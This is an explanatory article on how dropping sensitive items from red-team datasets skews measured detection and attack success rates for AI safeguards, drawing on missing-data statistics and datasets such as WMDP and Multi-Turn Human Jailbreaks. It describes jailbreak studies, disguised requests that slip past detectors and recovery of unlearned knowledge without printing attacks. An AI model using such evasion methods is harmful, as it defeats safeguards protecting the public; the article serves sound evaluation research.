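# How removing the most dangerous examples from red-team datasets biases estimates of AI robustness

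## What does a robustness figure for an AI safeguard measure?

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, use safeguards meant to stop people from getting harmful help, such as working malware or instructions for a weapon. One safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests. Another is a detector, which is a classifier, or a language model used as one, that flags harmful requests, harmful answers or attacks. The operator decides what happens to flagged messages, which might be blocked or passed to a human reviewer.

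Testers find out how well a safeguard holds up by attacking it, which is called red teaming. A red-team dataset is the set of prompts or conversations they write or collect to make a system misbehave. Running the safeguard on that dataset produces a percentage, which people use as evidence when they compare products or decide whether to release a model.

The dataset used to calculate a robustness figure seldom includes every example the testers collected. Curators remove some examples because they are too dangerous to circulate, and others because they are redundant or incomplete. The figure therefore doesn't include the safeguard's performance on the removed examples. How much this matters depends on what the figure is meant to measure.

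### The three rates

The detection rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of harmful examples that a detector flags. If a test set holds 200 harmful requests and the detector flags 180 of them, the detection rate is 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless examples that the detector wrongly flags. If it flags 20 of 1,000 harmless requests, the false-positive rate is 2%. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, since one that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Most detectors produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold at which a score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Even a small false-positive rate can produce many false flags. Among a million requests of which 1,000 are harmful, the detector in this example would catch 900 and also flag about 20,000 harmless ones.

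The attack success rate is the share of attacks that obtain a harmful answer from the whole system under test. Suppose testers send 50 attacks. The detector blocks 40, and the model refuses seven of the remaining ten and gives harmful answers to the other three. The detection rate is 80% and the attack success rate is 6%. Neither rate can substitute for the other because a prompt that passes a filter still has to elicit something harmful, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out.

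A robustness figure also depends on who or what decides which answers count as harmful. This is often another model, usually called a judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 responses from two language models. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the responses, so the entire spread came from the other 112. Two of the judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable, while human labels showed little difference between the models. The same team reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

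The effect of an imperfect judge follows from simple arithmetic. Write *a* for the true attack success rate, *t* for the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* for the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected figure is then

measured rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how a judge's errors can make two equally safe systems appear different. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. On one system, the judge misses more successful attacks than it wrongly counts as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the other, it does the reverse, and the measured rate is 60%.

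### How a dataset becomes a benchmark, and where examples leave it

To build a red-team dataset, testers may write prompts themselves, pay crowdworkers, run a public competition, fill in templates, have a language model generate the text, or reuse entries from existing datasets. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 144 open datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models. About half were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. Of the 59 datasets that appeared in 2024, 34 took some or all of their entries from older ones. Anything a curator deleted from an older dataset is also missing from every benchmark built on it, and the later team may have no way of knowing. Other material is missing because the people collecting the data declined to write it.

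Annotators then mark each example as harmful or harmless and usually assign it a category of harm, though procedures vary. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) used GPT-4 to sort the undisguised prompts, then had two AI safety experts review them independently. It required unanimous agreement for anything harmful or borderline, and the experts settled disagreements by discussion. A team with less time can drop the examples its annotators dispute, which is one of the less noticeable ways that examples are removed from a dataset.

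During cleaning, curators look for exact and near duplicates, conversations that break off halfway, entries with a missing field, and entries that fit none of the categories. Much of this is routine in any data analysis.

A team then decides what to release and to whom. It can publish the whole set, publish part of it, or require people to apply for access. The examples that remain after all these steps are the released examples, and the rest are the removed examples. If someone still has a copy of the removed examples, they are withheld, and a later evaluator could in principle go back to them; otherwise they are gone. Some datasets are never released at all. Röttger and colleagues looked at 29 leading model releases, of which 16 reported safety results, and in 11 of those 16 the developer had used undisclosed data of its own.

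Examples can drop out even after a dataset has been released and others use it as a benchmark to compare systems, because a detector sometimes returns no verdict or a judge gives no grade. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the judge abstained on a number of long, substantive answers. Counting those as failed attacks would have understated the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence.

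Statistically, all of these are missing data. Whether they distort a result depends on whether the reason they are missing is related to how the detector would have performed on them.

### The kind of figure that detectors now achieve

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*, which gives a good picture of the current field. Some systems were dedicated safety classifiers, and others were general-purpose language models prompted to act as detectors. The main test set contains 1,400 requests, with 100 in each of eleven categories of harm and 300 harmless ones. A second set pairs requests with answers, to test detectors that read what the model writes.

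The leading systems flagged between 92.9% and 94.9% of the harmful requests and between 94.3% and 96.1% of the harmful answers, most with false-positive rates under 2%. ShieldGemma 2B, a small dedicated classifier, was at the low end, flagging about 18%. Dedicated detectors as a class have improved quickly. In the 2025 predecessor of this benchmark, Mariaccia and colleagues found that the dedicated detector LLM Guard flagged no more than 3.3% of plainly worded harmful questions in any category. They also found that asking GPT-4 whether a question was harmful worked better overall than any dedicated product they ranked.

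A figure of about 95% is real and could reasonably impress a buyer, but it describes performance on clear-cut material, because the test sets leave out borderline content. On requests disguised to slip past safeguards, the system with the highest detection rate in BELLS-O reached 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests in similar disguises, which would make it useless for most purposes. Results also vary between benchmarks. ShieldGemma missed roughly 82% of the harmful requests in BELLS-O and 50.2% of the harmful items in *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderators. Differences in version or settings may account for some of that gap, but a detector's detection rate still depends on the test.

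### A figure about which examples?

The target population of a robustness figure is the full set of examples it is meant to describe. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of a publication by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed list of questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider set of similar questions from which the test is drawn. Generalized accuracy needs wider error margins, and evaluators may not make clear which of the two they want to measure.

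Whether a removed example counts as missing depends on what the figure is meant to describe. If it describes only the released list, nothing is missing and the figure is accurate, though attackers may use other prompts. Most people who quote a detection rate mean it to apply more broadly, so they need to say which population of requests it covers, and several choices are reasonable. A company running a chatbot may care about next month's harmful requests from its users, while a government evaluator may care about a handful of skilled and patient people. These populations differ in ways that change the result. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that the same detectors catch a smaller share of the harmful requests that a model would answer than of those it would refuse.

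BELLS-O has the same number of requests in each of its eleven categories. This is a sensible way to compare products, but it doesn't reflect real traffic, where some kinds of request are much more common than others.

Published work often leaves the population undefined. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate only makes sense as an estimate of a probability, so a study must state its distribution of harmful requests, its criterion for success and the conditions for the attacker. They write that many studies go straight from a vague notion of safety to a dataset and a score. One example is a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, ten of which concerned political activities. An earlier study had reported attack success above 80% in that category for two OpenAI models. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests against OpenAI's policy, they found one clear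 violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that broke no rule.

The datasets themselves offer little help, because they were never parts of one project. Röttger and colleagues sorted their 144 by purpose:

| Purpose | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Several aspects of safety at once | 53 |
| Social and demographic bias | 33 |
| One narrow aspect of safety | 25 |
| Ethical, moral or social values | 23 |
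| Other, such as moderation data and competition prompts | 10 |

The smallest dataset in the review has 40 entries and the largest has 21.5 million. English is the only language in 113 of the datasets, and very few contain natural exchanges between people and language models. The review recommends that dataset builders state which users an evaluation is meant to represent, such as vulnerable people or deliberate attackers. Stating what a test omits would be just as useful, but it is uncommon. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that 34% specify the risks they do not cover.

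### Average, severity-weighted rate and worst case

Even when the target population is settled, a reader can interpret a published rate as any of three different quantities. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the target population consists of 1,000 harmful requests, divided into groups. An evaluator has weighted each group by severity, meaning how much harm a request would do if it got through, and a detector performs as follows.

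| Group | Requests | Flagged | Detection rate | Severity weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 900 | 855 | 95% | 1 |
| Serious | 90 | 81 | 90% | 10 |
| Catastrophic | 10 | 4 | 40% | 100 |

The average detection rate counts every request equally: 940 out of 1,000, or 94%. This is the quantity that benchmarks nearly always report.

The severity-weighted rate counts each request in proportion to its weight. The weights sum to 2,800 and the flagged requests account for 2,065 of that, so the rate is about 74%. This is closer to the right number for anyone who cares about total harm, but it is as arbitrary as the weights. Few evaluators attempt it. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of their 210 benchmarks rely on pass-or-fail proportions, while 36 distinguish levels of severity and 14 of those justify the levels in a principled way. A pass-or-fail count can hide severity in practice as well as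 in invented tables. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) describes a defence for AI agents that reduced the attack success rate to zero on a binary count, although one episode, 2% of the total, still reached level 4 on a graded severity scale.

The worst case is the safeguard's performance at its weakest point, which in the table is the catastrophic group, at 40%. It may be even worse against a determined attacker, who does not draw requests at random and can try again. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method was counted as successful if the best of 392 sampled responses was harmful, while the second was judged on a single response. An attack that works one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the two scores measured different things.

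When failures are rare, testing reveals little about the worst case. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) quantifies this by comparing the hypothesis that a model does a certain harmful thing on one prompt in 1,000 with the hypothesis that it does so on one in 2,000. A test of 520 prompts will find no failures 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% of the time at the lower. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence against it. If the two rates are one in 100 and one in 200, a clean run of only 138 prompts is enough to halve the odds.

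Removing examples changes the three quantities by very different amounts. If a curator deletes the ten catastrophic requests from the example because they are too dangerous to share, the average rises only from 94% to 94.5%, but the severity-weighted rate rises from 74% to 92.5%, and the rate for the weakest remaining group is 90%. Deletion can also lower the severity-weighted rate. If the detector had flagged all ten of those requests, that rate would have been 95%, and deleting them would have reduced it to 92.5%.

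## Which examples are removed as too sensitive, and who decides?

The people who build a red-team dataset usually decide which examples are too dangerous to publish, sometimes with help from outside experts or lawyers. In the procedures they describe, they judge an example by what a reader could do with it, not by whether a detector would catch it, so any effect of removing examples on a detection rate is accidental. Published accounts of these decisions range from a description of a three-stage review to half a sentence in a conference checklist.

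### Weapons knowledge and export law

The fullest account concerns WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the set to measure how much hazardous knowledge a model has and to test ways of removing that knowledge. WMDP contains no attacks, so it is a red-team dataset only in a loose sense. Its builders still faced the usual problem that a thorough test of dangerous knowledge is also a convenient collection of it.

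Much of the exclusion from WMDP happened before anyone wrote a question. The team divided knowledge into three categories: general science, which models should keep; openly hazardous material, which the team didn't want to publish; and material in between. WMDP covers the third category, which includes precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous material. The team also kept some areas of biology out of the public benchmark.

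Experts then reviewed the questions, and each flagged any that seemed sensitive based on their own view of the risks. The team dropped flagged questions immediately. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those fields. Finally, outside lawyers assessed whether publication would comply with US export controls.

The team identified 122 sensitive biosecurity questions and kept them as a private test set, while the published version has 4,157 questions. There is no count of sensitive questions for chemistry or cybersecurity. In the first step, any expert could veto a question, but the experts had no shared definition of "sensitive", so a different group would probably have removed different questions.

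The lawyers were applying a different standard, which was whether publication would be legal under US export rules. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military items and related technical data, and the Export Administration Regulations cover a wider range of goods, software and technology, including much that has civilian uses. Both can apply to information as well as hardware, so they can affect a public download that people abroad can open. Lawyers and biologists can reach different conclusions about the same file, because biologists consider whether it would help someone make a weapon, and some facts are legal to publish but unwise to gather in one place.

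### How many attacks are missing from Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks?

The same export rules shaped Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, a 2024 dataset of conversations in which people talked a language model into giving harmful answers. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues had experienced red teamers attack four defended models using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The red teamers also tried to recover biosecurity knowledge from a fifth model that had been trained to forget it, a process called "unlearning". The team compiled the successful conversations into the dataset.

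With support from legal counsel, the team removed many items on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security before release. It also deleted all of the models' answers. The public version has 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations.

Neither the dataset description nor the ethics statement gives the number removed, but other results in the paper allow a rough estimate. A chart of the tactics used shows 685 successful attacks on the HarmBench requests. The red teamers also succeeded on 51.2% of 43 biosecurity questions, which adds 22 for a total of 707. If each success produced one conversation, 170 conversations are missing from the release.

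Some of those may have been left out because the dataset consists of multi-turn attacks, and about 8% of the HarmBench successes and 14% of the biosecurity successes took a single turn. That accounts for about 60 conversations and leaves about 110 that the team probably removed as sensitive. By this estimate, the dataset is missing between a sixth and a quarter of the eligible attacks, all of which had worked against a defended model and most of which came from three subjects.

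The team argued that publishing the rest would add little risk because many similar handwritten attacks already circulate. This is reasonable, but it means the public file over-represents material that was never the main worry. Someone who tests a detector on this file learns much less about how it handles weapons-related requests than the original collection could have shown.

### Answers are more sensitive than requests

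Deleting all the models' answers also limits which detectors can be tested on the dataset. A detector that uses only users' messages can still run, but one that checks the model's answers has no input. A detector designed to follow the whole exchange gets only the user's side, which is a serious handicap when most of the attacks unfold over several turns.

Answers are more sensitive than requests because they may contain the actual instructions, such as a weapon recipe. The risk that true information will do damage by spreading is called an information hazard. Waibl and colleagues note that datasets of genuinely harmful answers are scarce, and think they should be. They included such answers in BELLS-O, but people have to request access, and the team considers that part the most sensitive of its four datasets.

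A third option is to keep the example and blank out the dangerous details. The release plan for *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of whether models disclose hazardous biomedical information, includes public descriptions of the 24 core scenarios, with placeholders for restricted names, quantities and procedures. Other material is under restricted access. Readers can still see how the test works and how many scenarios it has.

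However, sanitized text is a poor substitute for the original when testing a detector. The detector may have flagged the original because it named a particular pathogen, so replacing the name with a placeholder could make the example harder to catch. The placeholder could also look suspicious, making the example easier to catch. Only running the detector on both versions would show which effect is larger. *BioDisclose* offers the sanitized material so that others can inspect its method, and the material serves that purpose well. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes another way for outsiders to check a result, in which a review panel examines it while the prompts stay private.

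### Examples that nobody writes

Some sensitive examples are missing because researchers decided not to write them. BELLS-O has a category for harm to minors, which covers endangering, exploiting or sexualising anyone under 18. For most categories, Waibl and colleagues wrote 30 of the 100 requests themselves, took 40 from existing datasets and generated 30 with a language model. For ethical reasons, they wrote none on harm to minors. Existing datasets couldn't supply enough requests to replace them, so the language model generated 70 of the 100 requests in this category and the other 30 came from those datasets.

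The category is full, but most of it comes indirectly from a single outside source. The language model normally worked from the team's handwritten examples. For this category, it had to start from examples in one of the existing datasets. If that dataset lacks some form of abuse, BELLS-O may well lack it too.

The larger synthetic share probably has little effect on the scores by itself. Across all categories, 20 of 24 detectors flagged synthetic requests slightly more often than non-synthetic ones, with a median gap of 2.8 percentage points across all 24. If that gap also holds for harm to minors, raising the synthetic share from 30% to 70% would add about 1.1 points to the detection rate in that category and 0.1 points to the average over all eleven categories. The narrow range of topics is a bigger concern, and these figures can't measure its effect.

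Child-protection law can be stricter than a team's own ethics. Many countries ban possessing sexual material involving children as well as distributing it, and some include written text in the ban. A team under such a law may have to destroy an example it would otherwise lock away. Waibl and colleagues cite only ethics, but two of them still read and approved every request in the category.

Measures to protect red-teamers' welfare also affect which attacks they write. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers to attack models built by the AI company Anthropic. After interviewing professionals who deal with abusive content online, the researchers warned participants about upsetting material and let them choose topics they could tolerate. Participants generally enjoyed the task and reported no serious distress.

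This was a decent way to treat the workers, but it let their preferences determine what the dataset covered. Roughly 50 of them produced about 80% of the attacks, so a topic that this group disliked could be almost absent. Nobody can count these gaps afterwards, because the dataset has no record of the attacks that workers didn't want to write.

### Personal data

Some participants in Ganguli and colleagues' study tried to make the models reveal personal information, and the resulting conversations contained details such as addresses, phone numbers and passport numbers. Before publishing, the team ran an automatic filter that looks for text in these formats, checked a sample of the matches by hand, and removed every match. The models had invented some of the details, including an address that didn't exist.

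This filter is likely to remove successful attacks more often than failed ones. If someone asks for a person's phone number and the model supplies one, the filter catches the number and removes the conversation. If the model refuses, the conversation may contain no number and stay in the dataset. The released data could therefore make the models look better at protecting personal information than they were. The size of the effect is unknown because the paper doesn't include counts from before and after filtering. Its table of attempts adds up to 38,961, the same as the number of attacks in the release.

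### When the filter itself is a mystery

The privacy filter's exact search pattern is public, but the filter used for AutoRed, a pair of test sets with prompts generated by a language model, is not. For *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) generated two million prompts and used a trained scoring model to select 7,162 that seemed most likely to draw harmful answers. In response to a question about safeguards for risky releases on the standard NeurIPS conference checklist, they wrote that users must accept a responsible-use policy and that the dataset had been "filtered to exclude unsafe, highly sensitive, or illegal content".

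This is hard to interpret, because the prompts exist to provoke unsafe answers, and a filter that removed everything unsafe in the ordinary sense would defeat the purpose. Perhaps the team deleted only openly dangerous requests and kept those that look innocent. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, rated fewer than 18% of the prompts unsafe, but that figure doesn't show what the filter did, because the team designed the prompts to be subtle in the first place. The checklist answer doesn't specify who applied the filter, how they applied it, or how many prompts it removed.

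The paper mentions only the scoring model when it explains how the two sets reached their final sizes. If the sensitivity filter was applied later, the published attack success rates, such as 81.8% against GPT-4o on the harder set, were measured partly on prompts missing from the download. Another researcher using the downloaded data could then repeat the test correctly, get a different result and be unable to explain it.

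Counting the removed examples is not difficult. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a dataset of attacks on AI agents that operate a simulated control room, reports that 217 of 574 sessions remained after filtering and lists the criteria, which concern errors, incomplete sessions and ambiguous scores. A team could likewise publish the number of examples before and after removing sensitive ones without revealing anything dangerous. A breakdown by subject would be even more useful, though for a very small category it might hint at what the team had found.

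### The case for releasing everything

Ganguli and colleagues listed arguments for and against publishing their attacks. One argument for publishing was that it would encourage a norm of sharing red-teaming results, so that others could find and fix safety failures sooner. Researchers could also use the data to build classifiers, develop automated testing and study how attacks work. An earlier public dataset of about 5,000 adversarial conversations had already proved useful. Many research groups could not afford such a project themselves, since the crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold.

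They published the data despite noting several risks. Someone could use it to train a deliberately harmful model or to find weaknesses in systems already in use. Readers might come across upsetting material, and the privacy filter might have missed something. People could also pick out the nastiest examples to embarrass the company.

I would expect the balance to differ today.

Their objections don't cover dangerous technical knowledge in the models' answers, a main concern behind the removals in 2024. This omission made sense in 2022, because the participants were crowdworkers of unknown expertise and the models were far weaker than current ones.

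There are still good reasons for openness. Li, Pan and colleagues built WMDP partly because developers kept their own tests of dangerous capabilities private, which prevented outside researchers from working on the problem. As a compromise, they published most of the questions and withheld the most dangerous ones. This protects the public, and if the team records what it withheld, it can still check later how the published set differs from the full one. The table shows that published accounts seldom make this check possible.

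| Dataset | What is missing | Who decided | Number missing | Do the items still exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Sensitive questions | Experts working with Li, Pan and colleagues; outside lawyers checked export rules | 122 in biosecurity; unknown in other fields | Yes, for the 122 |
| Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks | Many attacks on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security; all model answers | Li, Han and colleagues, with legal counsel | Unpublished; roughly 110 to 170 conversations | Unknown |
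| AutoRed | "Unsafe, highly sensitive, or illegal content" | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| BELLS-O | Handwritten requests on harm to minors | Waibl and colleagues | 30 places, filled from other sources | No, nobody wrote them |
| Anthropic's 2022 red-team data | Conversations that matched a personal-data filter | Ganguli and colleagues | Unknown | Unknown |

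## When does a missing example bias the estimate?

Suppose a team collects 1,000 harmful prompts and treats them as its target population. Curators release 800 and remove 200 as too sensitive. A detector flags 720 of the released prompts, so the published detection rate is 90%. If the detector would flag only 100 (50%) of the removed prompts, the true rate is 820 out of 1,000, or 82%, and the published figure is 8 points too high.

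The published figure can also be too low. If the detector would flag 196 of the 200 removed prompts, the true rate is 91.6%, which is 1.6 points above the published figure. An outsider who has only the released prompts sees 720 of 800 flagged in either case.

### Rubin's three classes

Statisticians sort missing data by the process that made it go missing. The scheme goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), which sets out when an analyst can safely ignore that process.

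Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) when every example has the same chance of going missing. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, an introductory text, gives the example of a weighing scale with a flat battery. In red teaming, a storage fault might wipe 200 of the 1,000 files at random, or a curator might randomly select 800 prompts to shorten the test. The missing prompts then differ from the others only by chance, and the released rate is right on average.

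Data are missing at random, a confusing name, when the chance of going missing varies only with features that somebody recorded. The scale fails more often on soft surfaces, say, and its owner wrote down the surface each time. For a red-team example, suppose curators publish nearly all the ordinary prompts but only about a third of those on weapons, and draw lots within each category. The totals from the running example could then break down like this:

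| Category | Released | Flagged | Removed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 720 | 684 (95%) | 20 | 19 (95%) |
| Weapons | 80 | 36 (45%) | 180 | 81 (45%) |

Within each category, the detector does equally well on released and removed prompts. The overall figure is 8 points too high because the category that the detector handles badly makes up too small a share of the release. But anyone who knows the category totals can calculate the correct figure from the released prompts, since 95% of 740 plus 45% of 260 is 820 out of 1,000, or 82%.

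Data are missing not at random when the chance of going missing depends on the outcome even after accounting for everything recorded. For example, the scale might fail to record heavy objects more often than light ones. In red teaming, curators might read the weapons prompts one by one and remove those with the most usable detail. If that detail also affects whether the detector flags a prompt, the flag rate can differ between removed and remaining prompts in the same category. Suppose the detector would flag only 27 of the 180 removed weapons prompts, not 81. The true rate would be 76.6%, but the calculation from category totals would still give 82%.

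Mai, Du and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias*, write the condition compactly for classifiers with missing training labels. It carries over to a detector's verdicts. Let *X* be the recorded features of a prompt, let *D* be 1 if the detector flags it and 0 if not, and let *S* be 1 if the curators release it and 0 if they remove it. Removal is missing at random if

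*P*(*S* = 1 given *X* and *D*) = *P*(*S* = 1 given *X*),

and missing not at random if the two sides differ. In words, once the category and other recorded features are known, learning the detector's verdict shouldn't change the odds that the curators released the prompt.

The terms have changed a little since 1976. *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) points out that Rubin's paper never used the term "missing completely at random". It had two conditions that together mean the same thing: the missing data are missing at random, and the observed data are "observed at random". Rubin required both for conclusions based on how an estimate would vary over repeated samples, which is how people usually read a percentage with an error margin. Likelihood and Bayesian methods need only the first condition, plus a technical condition on the model's parameters.

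Rubin's definition also covered only the pattern of gaps that occurred, whereas most later authors mean every pattern that the process could have produced. Seaman and colleagues describe two statisticians who disagreed about whether a dataset with no gaps counted as missing at random. One said it did, while the other objected that a value's chance of going missing would have depended on the value. The same question could arise for a red-teaming group if its rule is to delete the most dangerous prompts and one batch happens to contain none. The rule removes nothing from that batch but could bias the next one, so the broader definition is more useful to a group that collects data repeatedly.

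Researchers can't tell from the released prompts which class applies. In the weapons example, the released columns of the table are the same whether the detector would flag 81 of the removed prompts or 27. The National Academies' *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) states that inference from incomplete data rests on subjective, untestable assumptions about the missing values, and that users of common methods often don't know which assumptions they are making.

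### Why removal for sensitivity is probably not random

Curators don't usually consult a detector before removing a prompt as too sensitive, but their decision can still be related to whether the detector would flag it, because both depend on the prompt's text. The details that worry a curator, such as the name of a particular agent or a precise description of a procedure, could make the prompt easier to flag, because a name stands out, or harder, because the text reads like ordinary laboratory work.

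Recorded features rarely capture how the removed prompts differ from the ones that were kept. A typical dataset labels each prompt with a category of harm and perhaps a language or a source. Within the biosecurity category, the prompts that experts removed probably differ from those they kept in detail and expertise, and the dataset records neither. For many datasets, nobody published how many prompts each category lost, so even the category can't serve as a recorded feature.

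Social surveys provide examples of both situations. *Nonresponse Bias* (2013), a National Research Council chapter on people who don't answer surveys, describes a US survey of adult education that women were more likely to answer than men. Each person's sex was known, and adjusting for it solved the problem. In another case, surveys overestimate how many people volunteer because volunteers are also more willing to answer surveys. The usual adjustments can't remove this bias, because it also occurs within demographic groups. A dataset stripped of its most sensitive prompts is probably closer to the volunteering case, since it doesn't record the trait that drives removal.

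Some benchmarks openly select items based on how models performed on them. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation for language models, uses items that had tricked a panel of models, and some of the models it ranks come from the same developers as the panel. To check for bias, *M-GATE* compared each developer's scores on the full benchmark with its scores on items that qualified without that developer's panel model. Scores for OpenAI's models changed by −0.014 and Google's by +0.022, less than the sampling noise of 0.03 to 0.04. Selecting on outcomes can therefore have little effect on particular scores, although *M-GATE* still advises caution about models related to the panel. The check also covers only the selected items, so it can't repeat the selection from all the candidates.

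Accidental gaps may also bias the estimate. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates all three classes of missing data in language-model test results. It lists safety refusals, along with slow connections and rate limits, as causes of data missing completely at random. That is doubtful for red-team data, since models refuse some kinds of request far more than others. Karne found that detectors catch refused requests more often, so if the evaluation pipeline loses those requests, the detector looks worse than it is.

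When curators remove prompts for sensitivity, they could make the data missing at random, or close to it, by changing how they choose which prompts to remove. They could choose by lottery within each category, as in the table. Or they could give every prompt a sensitivity score, let the chance of release depend only on that score, and keep the scores of both released and removed prompts. The data could also be missing at random by luck, if the detector's performance happened not to vary with sensitivity within a category.

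Removing a whole category meets the formal condition, because the category alone determines what is missing. But if no weapons prompts remain, the release contains no information about how the detector handles them, even if we know there were 260. A strict cutoff on a sensitivity score causes the same problem for every example above the cutoff. Any correction based on recorded features needs some released examples of each kind.

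### The exact size of the bias

The bias follows from a few lines of algebra. *D* and *S* have the same meaning as before, and *P* stands for a share of the whole target population. The released rate is the share of released prompts that the detector flags:

released rate = *P*(*D* = 1 and *S* = 1) / *P*(*S* = 1) = 0.72 / 0.8 = 0.90.

Now subtract the true rate, *P*(*D* = 1), and put everything over the same denominator:

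released rate − true rate = [*P*(*D* = 1 and *S* = 1) − *P*(*D* = 1) × *P*(*S* = 1)] / *P*(*S* = 1).

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of *D* and *S*, a measure of how far detection and release go together. The bias is therefore

released rate − true rate = Cov(*D*, *S*) / *P*(*S* = 1).

In the running example, the covariance is 0.72 − 0.82 × 0.8 = 0.064. Dividing by 0.8 gives 0.08, the 8 points found earlier.

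A second form is easier to use. The true rate is a mixture of the rates on released and removed prompts:

true rate = *P*(*S* = 1) × (rate on released) + *P*(*S* = 0) × (rate on removed).

Subtract this from the rate on released prompts. Since 1 − *P*(*S* = 1) is *P*(*S* = 0), the result is

released rate − true rate = *P*(*S* = 0) × (rate on released − rate on removed).

The formula gives 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.08 when the detector flags half of the removed prompts, and 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.98) = −0.016 when it flags 196 of them. It is exact for any set of prompts and needs no assumption about why the curators removed them. It also works for the attack success rate if *D* marks a successful attack, but a published rate that is too low then makes the system look safer than it is. This happens when the removed attacks succeeded more often than the released ones.

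The bias in the average detection rate equals the fraction of prompts removed times the difference in detection rate between the kept and removed prompts. Removing many prompts therefore causes no bias if the detector performs equally well on both groups. If curators remove 1% of the prompts, the average can be wrong by at most one percentage point, however badly the detector performs on the removed prompts.

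The National Research Council describes the same relationship for surveys, where the bias depends on the share of people who don't answer and on how they differ from those who do. In a compilation of 59 studies, the nonresponse rate had very little correlation with the bias. When the Pew Research Center compared a quick survey that 25% of people answered with a more thorough one that 50% answered, 77 of 84 results were statistically indistinguishable. Knowing how many prompts a curator removed is useful, but estimating the bias also requires knowing how those prompts differ from the ones the curator kept.

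Whether missing examples cause bias also depends on the statistic being estimated. *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues, 2026) defines selection bias as any difference between the distribution of the selected data and that of the population. By this definition, a dataset without its chemistry prompts has selection bias, but its overall detection rate is still correct if the detector flags chemistry prompts as often as the rest.

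### Why a larger dataset doesn't help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, tackled a question that a government agency might ask about any large, imperfect file: is it better to trust a 5% survey sample or administrative records that cover 80% of the population? The answer comes from splitting the covariance formula into three factors. With *f* for the share of the population that is in the dataset,

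released rate − true rate = (correlation of *D* and *S*) × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × (standard deviation of *D*).

Meng calls these factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. Problem difficulty is the standard deviation of *D*. For a yes-or-no outcome with true rate *p*, this is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), or about 0.384 when *p* is 0.82. With 80% of the prompts released, the data quantity factor is √(0.2/0.8), or 0.5. Data quality is the correlation, which is the covariance divided by the standard deviations of *D* and *S*, or 0.064 / (0.384 × 0.4) ≈ 0.42. Multiplying 0.42 by 0.5 and 0.384 gives the 8 points again.

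This form makes it possible to compare a biased dataset with a random sample. Meng defines the effective sample size as the size of a simple random sample that would have the same average squared error. For a large population, it is roughly

effective sample size = *f* / (1 − *f*) / (correlation)².

In the running example, the effective sample size is 4 divided by 0.173, or about 23. An estimate from the 800 released prompts therefore has as much error as one from a typical random sample of 23 from the original 1,000. In the milder case, where the detector flags 196 of the removed prompts, the correlation is only about −0.12 and the effective sample size is around 230 after adjusting for the small population.

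If the team collected ten times as many prompts in the same way, released 8,000 of 10,000, and got the same rates on both parts, the published rate would still be 90%, the true rate 82%, and the effective sample size 23. But the usual 95% margin of error would shrink from about 2.1 points to 0.7. The published rate would look more reliable while still being 8 points too high, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

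The margin of error measures only the variation that comes from randomly drawing prompts from those that could have appeared in the release. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same distinction for attack success rates, between sampling variation and systematic mismeasurement. They focus mainly on systematic mismeasurement, which confidence intervals and significance tests don't address. A random sample of 23 prompts would at least have a margin of about 16 points, so readers would know not to rely on the estimate too heavily.

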